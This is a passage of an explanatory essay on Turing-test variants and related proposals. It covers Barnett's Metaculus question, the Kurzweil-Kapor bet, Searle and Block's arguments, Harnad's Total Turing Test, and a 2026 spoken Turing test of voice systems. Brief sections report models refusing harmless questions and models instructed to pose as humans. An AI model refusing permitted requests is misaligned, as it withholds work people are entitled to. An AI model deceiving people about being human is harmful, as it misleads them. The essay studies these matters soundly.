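The computer scientist Peter Turney challenged this premise in 2001, when he described a program that estimated ratings like French's by counting how often words occurred near each other on web pages. The program had no body or childhood, but it used text written by people who had both. In 2012, French wrote that the huge quantities of recorded data then becoming available might change the prospects for the test. Language models have since learned from far more text than Turney's program used.

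In Zhang and colleagues' word-association task, trained classifiers beat the human judges. French's judge, who has survey results to consult, is closer to a classifier. So a version of the objection still holds, because a judge with enough data may detect a machine by small statistical differences that have nothing to do with intelligence. Jailbreaks can also reveal a machine without testing its intelligence, since they exploit the way developers build chatbots. A person would ignore the message or be puzzled by it, and neither response requires cleverness.

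### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a much stricter version of the Turing test for Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Barnett's question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), defines each word of its title:

- In a Turing test, the organisers tell an AI to pretend to be human and tell the judges to distinguish it from human confederates. The test may use any medium that allows natural language, so typed chat is enough.
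- In a long test, the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours.
- In an informed test, every judge and every confederate has an expert understanding of current AI and of the ways it fails.
- In an adversarial test, the judges do their best to unmask the AI and the confederates do their best to show that they are human.
- The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates.

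A credible published document must report the result, and Metaculus's administrators decide whether the test was well designed and free of cheating.

The confederates may matter as much as the judges. Unlike the human witnesses at the Royal Society in 2014, Barnett's confederates know what current models do badly and can volunteer it, which gives the judge expert help. There is little direct evidence on how much expertise helps. It seemed to help against the programs of 1991 but made no clear difference in San Diego. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from machines.

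The pass mark is generous. If there are five confederates, 20 per cent is one person, so a judge counts in the AI's favour by ranking it anywhere but last. The AI can therefore pass even if half the judges correctly pick it out as the machine by ranking it last. That is three times the rate expected from guessing, since a judge choosing at random among six witnesses would pick the AI one time in six.

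The number of confederates changes how generous the rule is. The table shows how many of them the AI must outrank, and how often a judge ranking at random would favour it. The AI always needs half the judges to favour it, so the further the last column rises above 50%, the easier a machine can be to detect and still pass.

| Confederates | Number the AI must outrank | Random rankings that favour the AI |
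|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 6 | 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% |

With one confederate, the rule is the same as in a three-party test with a pass mark of 50%. With five, the AI only has to seem more human than the least convincing confederate. An organiser could therefore change the difficulty of the test by inviting one more confederate.

This leniency is defensible because confederates differ in how human they seem, and the judges are experts who know exactly what they are testing. A machine that half of an expert panel ranked as more human than one confederate after two hours would have achieved far more than GPT-4.5 did in five minutes. But a machine could pass even if experts could tell it from a human.

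In October 2025, 175 forecasters on Metaculus put the likely date of a pass at 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That forecast predates every model in Kelly and colleagues' results. A separate Metaculus question about general AI also includes a two-hour test.

### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) uses a similar test with different safeguards. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. Kapor's reasons resembled French's. He thought that a machine without a human body and human experiences could not keep up the imitation under determined questioning.

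*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third who holds a middle position. The committee chooses three judges and three human confederates, called "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours per trial. The computer and the foils may invent their life stories.

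To pass, the computer must meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Second, when each judge ranks the witnesses from least to most human, the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils. The second condition guards against very trusting judges, who could call all four witnesses human because they give a separate verdict on each.

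| | Barnett's test | Kurzweil-Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least two consecutive hours | Two hours for each interview |
| Judges | Any number, all experts on AI | Three, chosen by the committee |
| Human witnesses | Any number, all experts on AI | Three, unknown to the judges |
| Medium | Any that allows natural language | Typed messages |
| Pass mark | Half the judges rank the AI above at least 20% of the humans | Two judges call the AI human, and its median rank matches or beats that of two humans |

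The bet has the stricter pass mark. With three human witnesses, the AI would need half the judges to rank it anywhere but last under Barnett's rule, while the bet requires it to do at least as well as most of the humans. Barnett is stricter about who takes part, since the bet's rules don't require the judges or foils to know anything about AI.

Because the bet's panel is small, the result depends a lot on luck. Suppose each judge has a 40% chance of taking the computer for a human. The chance that at least two of three do so is 35%. A full session has at least three trials, and the rules don't say how to combine them. If one successful trial were enough, the computer would meet the first condition about 73% of the time. If it had to succeed in all three, it would do so about 4% of the time. The committee can write more detailed procedures, and it would be wise to decide how to combine the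 trials before anyone sees a result.

The definition of "Human" excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including an external computer. Read literally, this would now stop a foil from asking a chatbot for help.

According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found Eugene Goostman lacking despite its announced pass, published a transcript of his own and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

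*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a Metaculus question about Kurzweil's bet. In October 2025, 525 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 85%. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were less confident in July 2025, when *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. That market pays out only if the Long Now Foundation announces that Kurzweil has won, so it also depends on someone organising the test and finding a suitable machine to enter.

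### Machines that refuse to play along

A suitable machine may be hard to find, because developers train commercial models to decline some requests that a person would accept. A judge might ask each witness for a cruel limerick about a politician. A confederate who wants to be recognised as human will write one, so the judge can identify a model that declines.

Models sometimes refuse harmless questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 0.6%, while the OpenAI and Google models never refused. These rates are low, but a judge with two hours and some knowledge of the models would look for topics that trigger refusals.

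Organisers could enter a model with its safeguards removed, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama. Only the developers can do this for the strongest commercial models, and they might not want to. Organisers could instead forbid the judges to make requests that the model would refuse, or tell the confederates to refuse them too. Either rule would restore some of the protection that programs had at the first Loebner contest.

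Training for honesty raises a similar difficulty. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on when an AI could pass a test like Barnett's or Kurzweil's, one trader argued that nobody will ever train an AI to lie well enough, so Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet. Another thought one side would most likely concede without a test. The San Diego results count against the stronger version of the first trader's argument, because a page of instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5, a commercial model, pose as a 19-year-old. Keeping up the pretence for two hours against experts is harder, but developers could attempt it without training a model specially to lie.

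The complaint is a fair warning about failures, though it doesn't make a pass any less impressive. If a model loses because it refuses to write the limerick, the judges have learned about its developer's policy but nothing about its intelligence.

The traders also discussed a machine that loses because it is too clever. One of them recalled a suggestion that Kapor would break the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory that way. The trader disagreed, because Kapor's argument had always been about how hard it is to imitate a person exactly. This reading of the bet seems right, and it is also a good reason not to treat the bet's outcome as a date for AGI.

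### People who would fail

Many people might fail these tests too. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are supposed to be easy, but only 80.3% of people's individual answers were right before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who answered it named a real treaty. A judge who used that question to identify machines would have mistaken most of these people for machines.

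*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that language models understand simple statements less well than people do. It argues that the earlier work overestimated people and underestimated the models. People and the weaker models both had particular trouble with questions where it might be reasonable to infer more than is strictly stated.

The usual reply is that a Turing test compares the machine with humans, not with an absolute standard. The human confederates face the same questions as the machine, so a trick question that fools everyone gives the judge no reason to prefer one witness over another. Under Barnett's rule, the AI only has to be more convincing than some of the humans.

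This works well when the confederates are ordinary people, but Barnett's are experts in showing that they are not machines. An intelligent person who had never thought about language models might look unconvincing beside them. Organisers could measure the problem by secretly putting such a person in the AI's place in some sessions and counting how often the judges rank them last. If the judges ranked ordinary people last half the time, a machine ranked last no more often would have matched them. Turing's man-and-woman game provided a human error rate for comparison in much the same way.

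### No domains of stupidity

Another proposal, with the slogan "no domains of stupidity", keeps the expert judges but doesn't require the AI to imitate a human. It counts an AI as generally intelligent if a determined questioner can't find any area in which it fails at things that ordinary people find easy. The AI can admit to being a machine, and it can be faster at arithmetic or know more about Shakespeare than a person plausibly would. It doesn't need slang, typing delays or an invented childhood. Because the test measures competence, French's questions about cereal names matter only if poor ratings lead to some practical mistake.

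The slogan covers every domain, but a judge can ask only a sample of questions. If a judge asks one question a minute for two hours, spread evenly over the 20 kinds of task in *Humanity's First Exam*, each kind gets six questions. An AI that fails 39% of the time at one kind of task would still have about a 5% chance of answering all six correctly. To be fairly sure that the failure rate in a single domain is below 3%, the judge would need about 100 correct answers in a row in that domain. Experts can do better by concentrating on likely weaknesses, which is a stronger reason for using them here than in a test of imitation.

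The result also depends on what counts as a domain. If one silly mistake is enough to fail a domain, no current model passes, and neither does any person. If a domain has to be a whole kind of task, the strongest models are much closer to passing. Kelly and colleagues found that when one of the 12 best models failed a question, this only weakly predicted failure on the other three versions. When such a model made any mistakes on a question, it usually still answered three of the four versions correctly all six times. These failures look more like isolated mistakes than an inability to do a whole kind of task, although they may still worry a person who relies on the model.

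Visual questions, such as counting objects that partly hide each other, were the clearest exception. Claude Fable 5.2 was consistently right on only 62% of them, compared with 83% of the mathematical and rule-following questions. A judge limited to typed messages would not have found this weakness.

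## Whether a test of intelligence should go beyond text

Some AI models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, have weaknesses with images, which is a practical reason to let judges use more than text. Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether a machine that handled every typed conversation perfectly could still lack intelligence, and whether a body would supply what was missing.

### The case for text alone

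Turing's line between physical and intellectual capacities can be turned into an argument with three premises:

1. A conversation can touch on any subject, so a judge can use it to examine any kind of thought.
2. A witness's voice, face and body make no difference to whether it thinks.
3. People already credit others with thought on the strength of writing alone, as when they correspond for years with a pen friend they have never met.

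If all three are true, adding a camera gives the judge no further evidence of the witness's intelligence and introduces a new source of prejudice.

The first premise is strong. Even the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who wants the test to include more than text, grants in *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001) that words may be able to express any possible proposition. But a witness that can describe a knot may be unable to tie one. The second premise is right about looks but less obviously right about perception. A deep voice isn't an intellectual ability, but hearing that a friend is upset might be. The third premise works for people because we know what else they can do. Someone who writes good letters can almost certainly recognise a cup, but we can't assume that of a machine that writes them.

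Robert French objects to the typed test and rejects adding other channels for the same reason. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he argues that passing a rigorous typed test already requires a human body and a human life. Adding a robot body is therefore like testing people's strength with a rock that nobody can lift, and then switching to a heavier rock. GPT-4.5's performance in short games makes it harder to believe that good typed conversation requires a body, although those games were not the rigorous questioning French had in mind.

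### Two machines that answer without thinking

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against relying on typed conversation, the Chinese room:

1. Suppose a computer passes the typed test in Chinese. It follows rules that tell it which symbols to send out when others come in, and the rules mention only the symbols' shapes.
2. Searle, who knows no Chinese, could sit in a locked room, follow the same rules by hand and send out the same replies.
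3. He would not understand a word of the conversation.
4. The computer has only the rules to go on, and Searle has those too, so the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

Some critics reply that Searle is only one part of the system and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) sides with Searle, but Harnad later conceded that the argument is not a proof, because a second mind that understands Chinese could conceivably arise in Searle's head.

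Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, agrees that the room doesn't understand, but uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument about what such a system can't do. It may produce the word "hamburger", but it can't look at a pizza, a taco and a kebab and say that none of them is a hamburger. It also can't follow spoken directions to the nearest Burger King.

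If Searle is right, following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He gives no reason to think that a typed test would miss an inability to converse, because he assumes that the Chinese room's replies are always as good as a Chinese speaker's. If AGI means the ability to do intellectual tasks, a machine could have it without understanding anything in Searle's sense.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes in detail the kind of machine that Shannon and McCarthy had imagined, with a stored reply for everything. A large team lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. Its replies are always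 sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the wit belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He extends his example to a robot, so it doesn't support adding a body to the test. If the robot's eyes deliver pictures made of a finite number of dots, it could see only finitely many sequences of pictures in an hour, and the programmers could in principle store a movement for each. So if the example shows that the typed test fails as a definition of intelligence, it shows the same for every purely behavioural test.

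Copeland's point about the size of such a table applies to both machines. If a judge had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 10⁸¹ possible conversations after 27 turns, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber used the physics of storing and sending information to calculate how long a test such a machine could pass. He reports in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that it could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. An ordinary typed test is therefore enough to rule out a memorising machine, though adding a camera would rule it out sooner, since a black-and-white picture 17 dots square has about 10⁸⁷ possible patterns.

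Shieber argues similarly against critics who say that intelligence requires more than the right behaviour. He thinks the typed test can also show that a machine meets the extra requirements, if we accept very strong evidence instead of logical proof. Schweizer replies that no amount of conversation can show that a machine connects its words with things. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami challenges Block's example itself, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

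Language models have revived the worry about stored replies. In *Post-Turing Methodology* (2020), Efimov imagines 4 billion people playing the imitation game in front of 2 billion judges, and a neural network trained on all the transcripts. Efimov expects the network to fool any judge by retrieving suitable phrases, with no intelligence. But billions of games would cover only a tiny fraction of possible conversations, so the network would have to do more than find an old phrase when a judge typed something new. Whether that counts as intelligence is a reasonable question, but Block's comparison to a toaster doesn't answer it, because it applies to a machine that only looks up stored replies.

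### Words and contact with things

Harnad's alternative is the Total Turing Test. To pass, a machine must do everything that real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from a person's. The machine therefore has to be a robot. Harnad gives two main reasons for this, only one of which concerns meaning.

The first argument for going beyond text is that people do far more than exchange words. They also recognise, pick up and sort objects. Harnad compares a theory that explains only some of these abilities to a law of motion that fits only some movements of some objects. Anyone could invent endless laws of that kind, and most would fail on new cases. The more a single machine must be able to do, the fewer wrong designs can pass the test. This argument is about competence, and it would still be good even if Searle were mistaken.

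The second reason is the "symbol grounding problem". Someone who tried to learn a language only from a dictionary written in that language would go from one unknown word to another forever. To get started, they would need to connect some words with things they had seen or handled. Harnad thinks that a machine with only text is in the same position, and that its words will mean nothing to it until it can pick out the things they refer to.

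He concludes from this that a machine without a robot's abilities probably couldn't keep up a typed conversation. He finds it hard to imagine one chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" without having encountered any. He adds that many animals can act in the world without language, but he knows of none that have language without being able to act. He also concludes that a machine that only processes symbols wouldn't have a mind even if it did keep up the conversation.

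Harnad calls the first conclusion a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, and language models are now the best evidence against it. GPT-4.5 won most of its Turing test games in San Diego without ever having handled a physical object. That is much better than Harnad expected ungrounded symbols to do, though it doesn't refute him, because his test requires a lifetime of correspondence.

One of his own examples is also out of date, because current models can answer questions about images. He suggested enclosing a photograph with a letter and asking the pen friend about the blue object in it, which he thought would leave a mere computer "completely nonplussed". Current models learn something about how things look without touching them, so grounding seems to come in degrees.

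A robot body may not be the only way to give a machine more contact with things. In *Tong Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Steven Novella describes a proposed test named after the Chinese word for "general". It requires an AI to have a body it can use to make things happen, but the body can be virtual. An AI that has to clean a room must work out for itself what needs doing, and should recognise that a $100 bill on the floor isn't rubbish. If virtual contact with things is enough, Harnad's argument supports testing a machine in a simulated room as much as it supports testing a robot.

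Harnad also claims that Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't apply to a robot. Searle had anticipated this by imagining that some of the symbols he received came from a robot's cameras and some of those he sent out moved its limbs, and he said that he still wouldn't understand anything. Harnad replies that Searle must then do everything the robot does, including the seeing. He leaves out part of the robot if he only receives symbols from the cameras, and if he looks at the objects himself, then he does see them.

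Schweizer adds that someone could tell the robot in Chinese to raise its right hand and hop on its left foot. The robot would do so, even though the man inside wouldn't understand the order. The man's lack of understanding therefore doesn't show that the robot lacks it too. This seems right, but the same reasoning applies to the original room, which answers questions that the man can't read. Schweizer's argument is a better defence of the critics who said that the whole room understands than of the idea that a machine needs a body.

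Blocking Searle's argument doesn't prove that the robot understands. Harnad accepts that no test of behaviour can guarantee a mind, and says that nobody has any evidence of a mind other than their own. In *Reaping the Whirlwind*, Hauser (1993) objects that this conflicts with his proposal to test more kinds of behaviour, since the added behaviour would be no evidence of a mind either. Harnad answers that failing can still count against a machine, and that a robot has more ways to fail than a machine that only exchanges text. That is true, but some intelligent machines will fail the added tests for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

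### How much has to match

Harnad later ranked tests by how much of a person the machine must match. He called one level t1, where the "t" stands for "toy", because a machine at that level does only a fragment of what people do.

| Level | What the machine must match | A machine that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | One fragment of human ability | A chess program |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in writing, for a lifetime | A pen friend that can't handle objects |
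| T3 | Everything a person can do in the world | A robot with silicon chips in its head |
| T4 | The inner workings of the body and brain as well | A body whose parts surgeons could exchange with ours, made of synthetic materials |
| T5 | Every physical detail | A manufactured body made of the same molecules as ours |

Harnad thinks T3 is the right standard. He asks the reader to imagine nine friends of 40 years who all turn out to be man-made, three each at T3, T4 and T5. He argues that none of them could safely lose their civil rights, and points out that people credit one another with minds without scanning their brains first.

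The example is a persuasive argument against demanding more than T3, but it also undermines the case for requiring T3 rather than T2. Harnad admits in a footnote that people would hesitate to switch off a lifelong pen friend after learning that it was a computer. Reluctance to harm a possible mind is a good reason for caution at both levels, but it is little evidence of which level a machine must reach to have a mind.

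The ranking also leaves a large gap between exchanging letters and a whole robot, with no level for a voice or a face on a screen. Harnad puts facial expressions in T3, and arguably blushing and dilating pupils too. A machine that never blushes could still do almost any job, so a T3 that requires blushing is partly a test of resemblance to humans rather than ability.

Schweizer (1998), in *The Truly Total Turing Test*, proposes a test that is stricter than T3 but doesn't examine the inside of the machine. He objects that Harnad tests a single robot in a world that already has language and culture, which humans as a species created for themselves. He therefore wants to test the kind of system the robot belongs to. A community of such machines would have to start in the surroundings that people's ancestors had before language, and develop a comparable language and culture of its own.

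In his 2012 paper, Schweizer supports this with a theory of meaning. Most people can't reliably tell gold from the mineral chalcopyrite, but they can talk about gold because their language community includes experts who can tell the difference. A newly built robot with English preinstalled has had no dealings with gold or with English speakers. Schweizer allows that it might join the community over time, but it would still depend on a language that a different kind of system had created, much as a chess program wins at a game it could never have invented.

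No individual person invented language, so the demand that machines invent one is about which kind of system deserves the credit. This requirement would make a poor test for AGI. Developers would have to build machines that knew nothing of human language, then wait for them to develop their own, which took people many thousands of years. They would also have to decide which machines belong to the same kind, and it isn't obvious whether GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra do. A smaller version might be useful, in which a group of AI systems works for months on an unfamiliar problem and judges look for new methods and concepts. That would test competence over time and require only typed text.

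### Working on the same side of the wall

Efimov's complaint is more about the typed test's influence on research than about what the test proves. Efimov calls the barrier between judge and witnesses the "Turing wall" and blames it for encouraging researchers to spend decades on chess, translation and other symbolic tasks while neglecting the physical world. The wall also prevents the human and the machine from solving problems together.

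Efimov sorts tests along two axes, from verbal to nonverbal and from virtual to physical. Turing's test is verbal and virtual, and Harnad's is one of the few that are verbal and physical. Image recognition tests are nonverbal and virtual. The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which robots responded to a mock nuclear disaster, was nonverbal and physical. Efimov argues that a system built to excel in one of these areas is useless in the others, and he wants developers to aim for more than one.

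This historical claim is exaggerated, because Turing also recommended giving a machine sense organs and teaching it English. The divisions have also weakened since Efimov wrote, because the same models now handle both text and images.

Efimov's point about working together has held up better. He would judge a machine by how well it and a human perform as a team, and he doesn't ask it to look or move like a person. He notes that many industrial robots have two-fingered hands. Harnad's judges might recognize such a robot as a machine as soon as it tied a shoelace, even if the knot was perfect. A test can therefore measure physical ability without requiring the machine to resemble a person.

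### From a phone call to an android

Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur, filled the gap between letters and robots in a 2007 blog post, *Updating the Turing Test*. He proposed replacing typed messages in stages:

1. In a phone call, or over an even clearer audio link, the judge must be unable to tell the computer from a person.
2. In a high-quality video call, the computer must also look like a person and read the judge's visual cues. The call might use 3-D goggles.
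3. In a meeting, the computer must control a fully realistic android body. The judge probably couldn't touch or weigh it, see whether it can eat, or keep it away from its charger for days. The test would cover its "presence", such as fluid movement and body language.

Templeton wasn't sure the third stage was necessary, because a good video call can already show most of what that stage would. He wanted a skilled judge for the final test.

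His first reason for the extra stages is that tone of voice, facial expression and body language are a large part of human communication and intelligence. This is a reason to test whether a machine can understand a sigh or a frown, but a weaker reason to require it to have a face, unless the aim is specifically humanlike intelligence.

The second reason is that the public would find a pass more convincing. Templeton thought people would need to be convinced before they accepted the consequences, which might include giving the machine rights. In the comments, he mentioned people falling in love over the phone as something that might persuade them.

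Whether this bears on intelligence depends on what a pass means. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes two views. On the first, passing is evidence that the machine imitates the relevant features of a thinking brain. On the second, a machine thinks if people react to it in the game as a thinking thing, so a more moving performance could matter in its own right. AGI is a matter of what a system can do, so public conviction is irrelevant to it. Such conviction could even mislead, since Templeton himself says people sometimes feel these channels more than they examine them.

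Templeton also admits in the comments that the extra channels "don't make the test any harder to pass". He expected developers to solve voice and video before they achieved AGI, so an AGI would already have both. According to the post itself, though, fooling even an unskilled person by video takes a much more sophisticated AI than fooling them by text. The two claims are consistent if video is a serious obstacle for a chatbot but a minor one for an AGI. In that case the extra channels mainly help to reject weak machines, and expert judges with trick questions might do that more easily.

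### Four hard cases

A paralysed person who writes with an eye-tracking device may be brilliant, so intelligence does not require the ability to move a body. This person could show their intelligence fairly in the typed test, but would fail the android stage and the Total Turing Test.

Block distinguishes what a system is disposed to do from what it has the capacity to do. A paralysed person keeps the capacity for intelligent action and lacks only the means to exercise it. A developer could say the same of a language model, claiming that it would put up shelves if it had arms. We have good grounds for believing this of the person, because other people with similar brains do put up shelves. The developer would need to test the claim by giving the model arms.

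Harnad considers a similar objection about blind people. He answers that researchers should model the normal case first, and that a mind can survive the loss of sight but probably not the loss of every sense. This is sensible advice for building a mind, but it doesn't make his test a fair way to decide who has one. The difficulty is smaller if the test is only for AGI, which requires the full range of tasks that people can do, because a machine that can't see may be highly intelligent and still fall short of that range. People would then have to agree on whether reading a face or catching a ball is an intellectual task.

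A mute person would struggle with the phone call in Templeton's test. They could use speech software, but the judge would probably take the synthetic voice for the machine's. On a video call the same person could use sign language, and a judge who signs would easily recognise them as human. Someone can therefore fail the first stage and pass the second, so Templeton's stages don't get steadily harder. The organisers could give every witness the same speech software, but then the judge couldn't hear the witnesses' own tone of voice, which was the reason for adding the phone call.

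Sounding natural is evidence that a witness is human, but the strength of that evidence depends on the equipment. Suppose that on a good phone line 60% of machines and 10% of people sound odd, and that a witness is equally likely to be a machine or a person. A witness who sounds odd then has an 86% chance of being a machine. If crackling on a poor line makes 70% of machines and 50% of people sound odd, that chance falls to 58%, only slightly better than guessing. Organisers should at least put both witnesses on the same line.

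The last case is a superb avatar with a weak mind behind it. Efimov describes E.LENA, a system from Sberbank's robotics laboratory that turns written text into video of a television presenter. A convincing face is not sufficient for intelligence, because viewers learn nothing from the presenter's appearance about the intelligence of the person or program that wrote the script.

In a live call, a careful judge could still expose the avatar by asking it hard questions, but a likeable face might make the judge more forgiving of bad answers. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on a discussion forum, warns that developers will build the first successful machines specifically to pass the test, and a developer can perfect an avatar's smile without improving its reasoning. Organisers could check for the face's influence by giving transcripts of the calls to a second panel that never sees the witnesses.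 If the avatar convinces the first panel but not the second, its face probably did much to persuade the first.

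## Spoken conversation as a requirement

A phone call, the first stage of Brad Templeton's test, carries several things that a transcript mostly leaves out:

- Timing. In easy conversation, people start their replies about a fifth of a second after the other person stops. That is too short a time to think of an answer, so listeners must plan their replies while still listening.
- Interruption. People cut in, finish each other's sentences and murmur "mm-hmm". Such a murmur, called a backchannel, means "go on", and a listener has to tell it from an attempt to take over.
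- Intonation and stress. Block's *Dessa*, a page by the payments company Block about its new voice model, gives the example "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code" (CUDA is software for programming graphics chips). Stressing "she" suggests that someone else stole it, while stressing "stole" suggests that she got it some other way.
- Hesitation and emotion. A long pause before "yes" may mean "no", and a shaking voice can contradict cheerful words.

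Understanding these cues is a matter of competence, while producing them is mainly a matter of resemblance.

### Three ways to build a voice system

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs, which the company used one after another in ChatGPT.

The first is a pipeline of three models. One turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third model turns the reply into speech. The language model receives only the transcript, so a sigh from the user is lost. Each handover also takes time.

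In the second design, a single model takes in and produces sound. Engineers often reserve the term "speech-to-speech" for models like this, though people also use it for any system that listens and talks. The model can in principle detect a sigh, but it still takes turns. Because it waits for silence before answering, it may interrupt someone who has only paused to think.

The third design is full-duplex, meaning the model listens while it speaks. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares this to a telephone call, and the older designs to a walkie-talkie. A full-duplex model decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, murmur or cut in. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, works this way. When a question needs more thought, GPT-Live passes it to a text model and keeps talking until the answer comes back.

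### A Turing test with recorded speech

In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine voice systems from 2024 and 2025 could pass as human. They describe the study as the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems.

Twenty-eight volunteers from ten countries and regions talked to the systems in a recording studio, in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. The systems tended to say that they were AI assistants, so the researchers tried to prevent this. In some conversations, the volunteer opened with an opinion, such as not understanding why anyone showers in the morning. In others, the researchers first told the system to play a part, such as the volunteer's mother hearing about a poor exam mark, and not to mention its identity. The researchers discarded any conversation in which the system still revealed that it was an AI.

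For comparison, the researchers used conversations between two people, some from existing collections and others newly recorded with the same opening lines. They also made a third set by having two text-to-speech programs read scripts in voices copied from the volunteers. Some scripts were lightly edited real conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the rest.

The judges were 397 people who played the test as an online game. They listened to a recording, decided whether the second speaker was human or a machine, and earned points for being right. By mid-September 2025 they had made 2,968 judgments. The table shows how often they judged each kind of speaker to be human.

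| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 87% | 70% |
| Nari text-to-speech, reading a script | 38% | not tested |
| Spark text-to-speech, reading a script | 26% | 37% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
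| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14% |

Li and colleagues set the pass mark at 50%, which is the chance level in a three-party test. Their judges heard one witness at a time, so a better comparison is how often they judged real people to be human. A system that scored 55% in English would have passed, even though judges took real people for human far more often. No system came near either standard, so all of them fail under both.

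The English figures are less reliable than the Chinese ones. Judges recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English, 70% in Chinese and 70% overall, which is possible only if nearly all the judgments of real people were in Chinese. The 87% may therefore rest on a few dozen judgments or fewer. Each system also had only nine test conversations per language, too few to rank the systems with confidence.

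The scripted voices did better than most of the live systems, although they too were synthetic. Li and colleagues conclude that voice quality is only part of the problem, and that the systems also struggle to fit what they say to the conversation. This seems right, although a scriptwriter has the advantage of knowing both sides of the conversation in advance.

People who knew more about AI were better judges. The most experienced group was right 79% of the time and the least experienced 64%. In Jones and Bergen's typed games, this knowledge made no clear difference. Expert judges may therefore be more useful in a spoken test than in a typed one, at least until developers remove the clues that experts have learned to listen for.

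### What gave the machines away

To find out why the systems failed, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students in AI rate the second speaker on 18 dimensions, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like).

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Meaning and habits of speech | Memory, logic, correct pronunciation, switching between languages, vague wording, fillers such as "um", metaphor and hints |
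| Delivery | Rhythm, intonation, stress, sounds that express emotion |
| Traces of a body | Breathing and mouth noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent |
| Persona | Excessive agreement, bookish phrasing |
| Emotion | Feeling in the words, feeling in the voice |

The systems came close to people on memory, logic and pronunciation. They did badly on delivery and emotion, because their rhythm was too regular and they stressed the wrong words or none at all. They rarely said "um" or audibly took a breath. They also did badly on persona, because they agreed, thanked and apologised too much. In one example, someone mentions a plan to spend five days in Korea and the system calls it an amazing, fantastic choice.

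These ratings are weaker evidence than the judges' verdicts. Three experts reviewed them, knowing which speakers were machines, and changed 29% of them by an average of about two points. An expert who expected machines to sound flat could have adjusted the ratings to match. The students' training in AI may have given them similar expectations.

Even if the ratings are accurate, several dimensions reward imperfection. A speaker seems more human when they are vague, slur words and hesitate, much as Turing's machine seems more human when it gets a sum wrong. Excessive agreement is different because it can also make advice worse.

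Li and colleagues also checked whether systems that reason better sound more human. They found a correlation of 0.05, but they compared only four systems. The 95% interval runs from about −0.96 to 0.96, so the data are consistent with almost any relationship.

The researchers then tested nine ready-made AI models as judges. The models were right 45% of the time on average, against 73% for people. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. Answering "machine" every time would have scored higher, because about two-thirds of the test recordings had a synthetic second speaker. But when Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the 18 ratings and base its verdict on them, it was right 96% of the time.

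### Listening to a recording and taking part in a call

The judges in Li and colleagues' study never spoke to a witness, so they couldn't ask a trick question, interrupt or say something odd to see how the witness would react. The researchers also removed many of the human conversations that contained interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't imitate interruptions. They evened out the volume and the pauses too, so a slow reply no longer revealed a machine.

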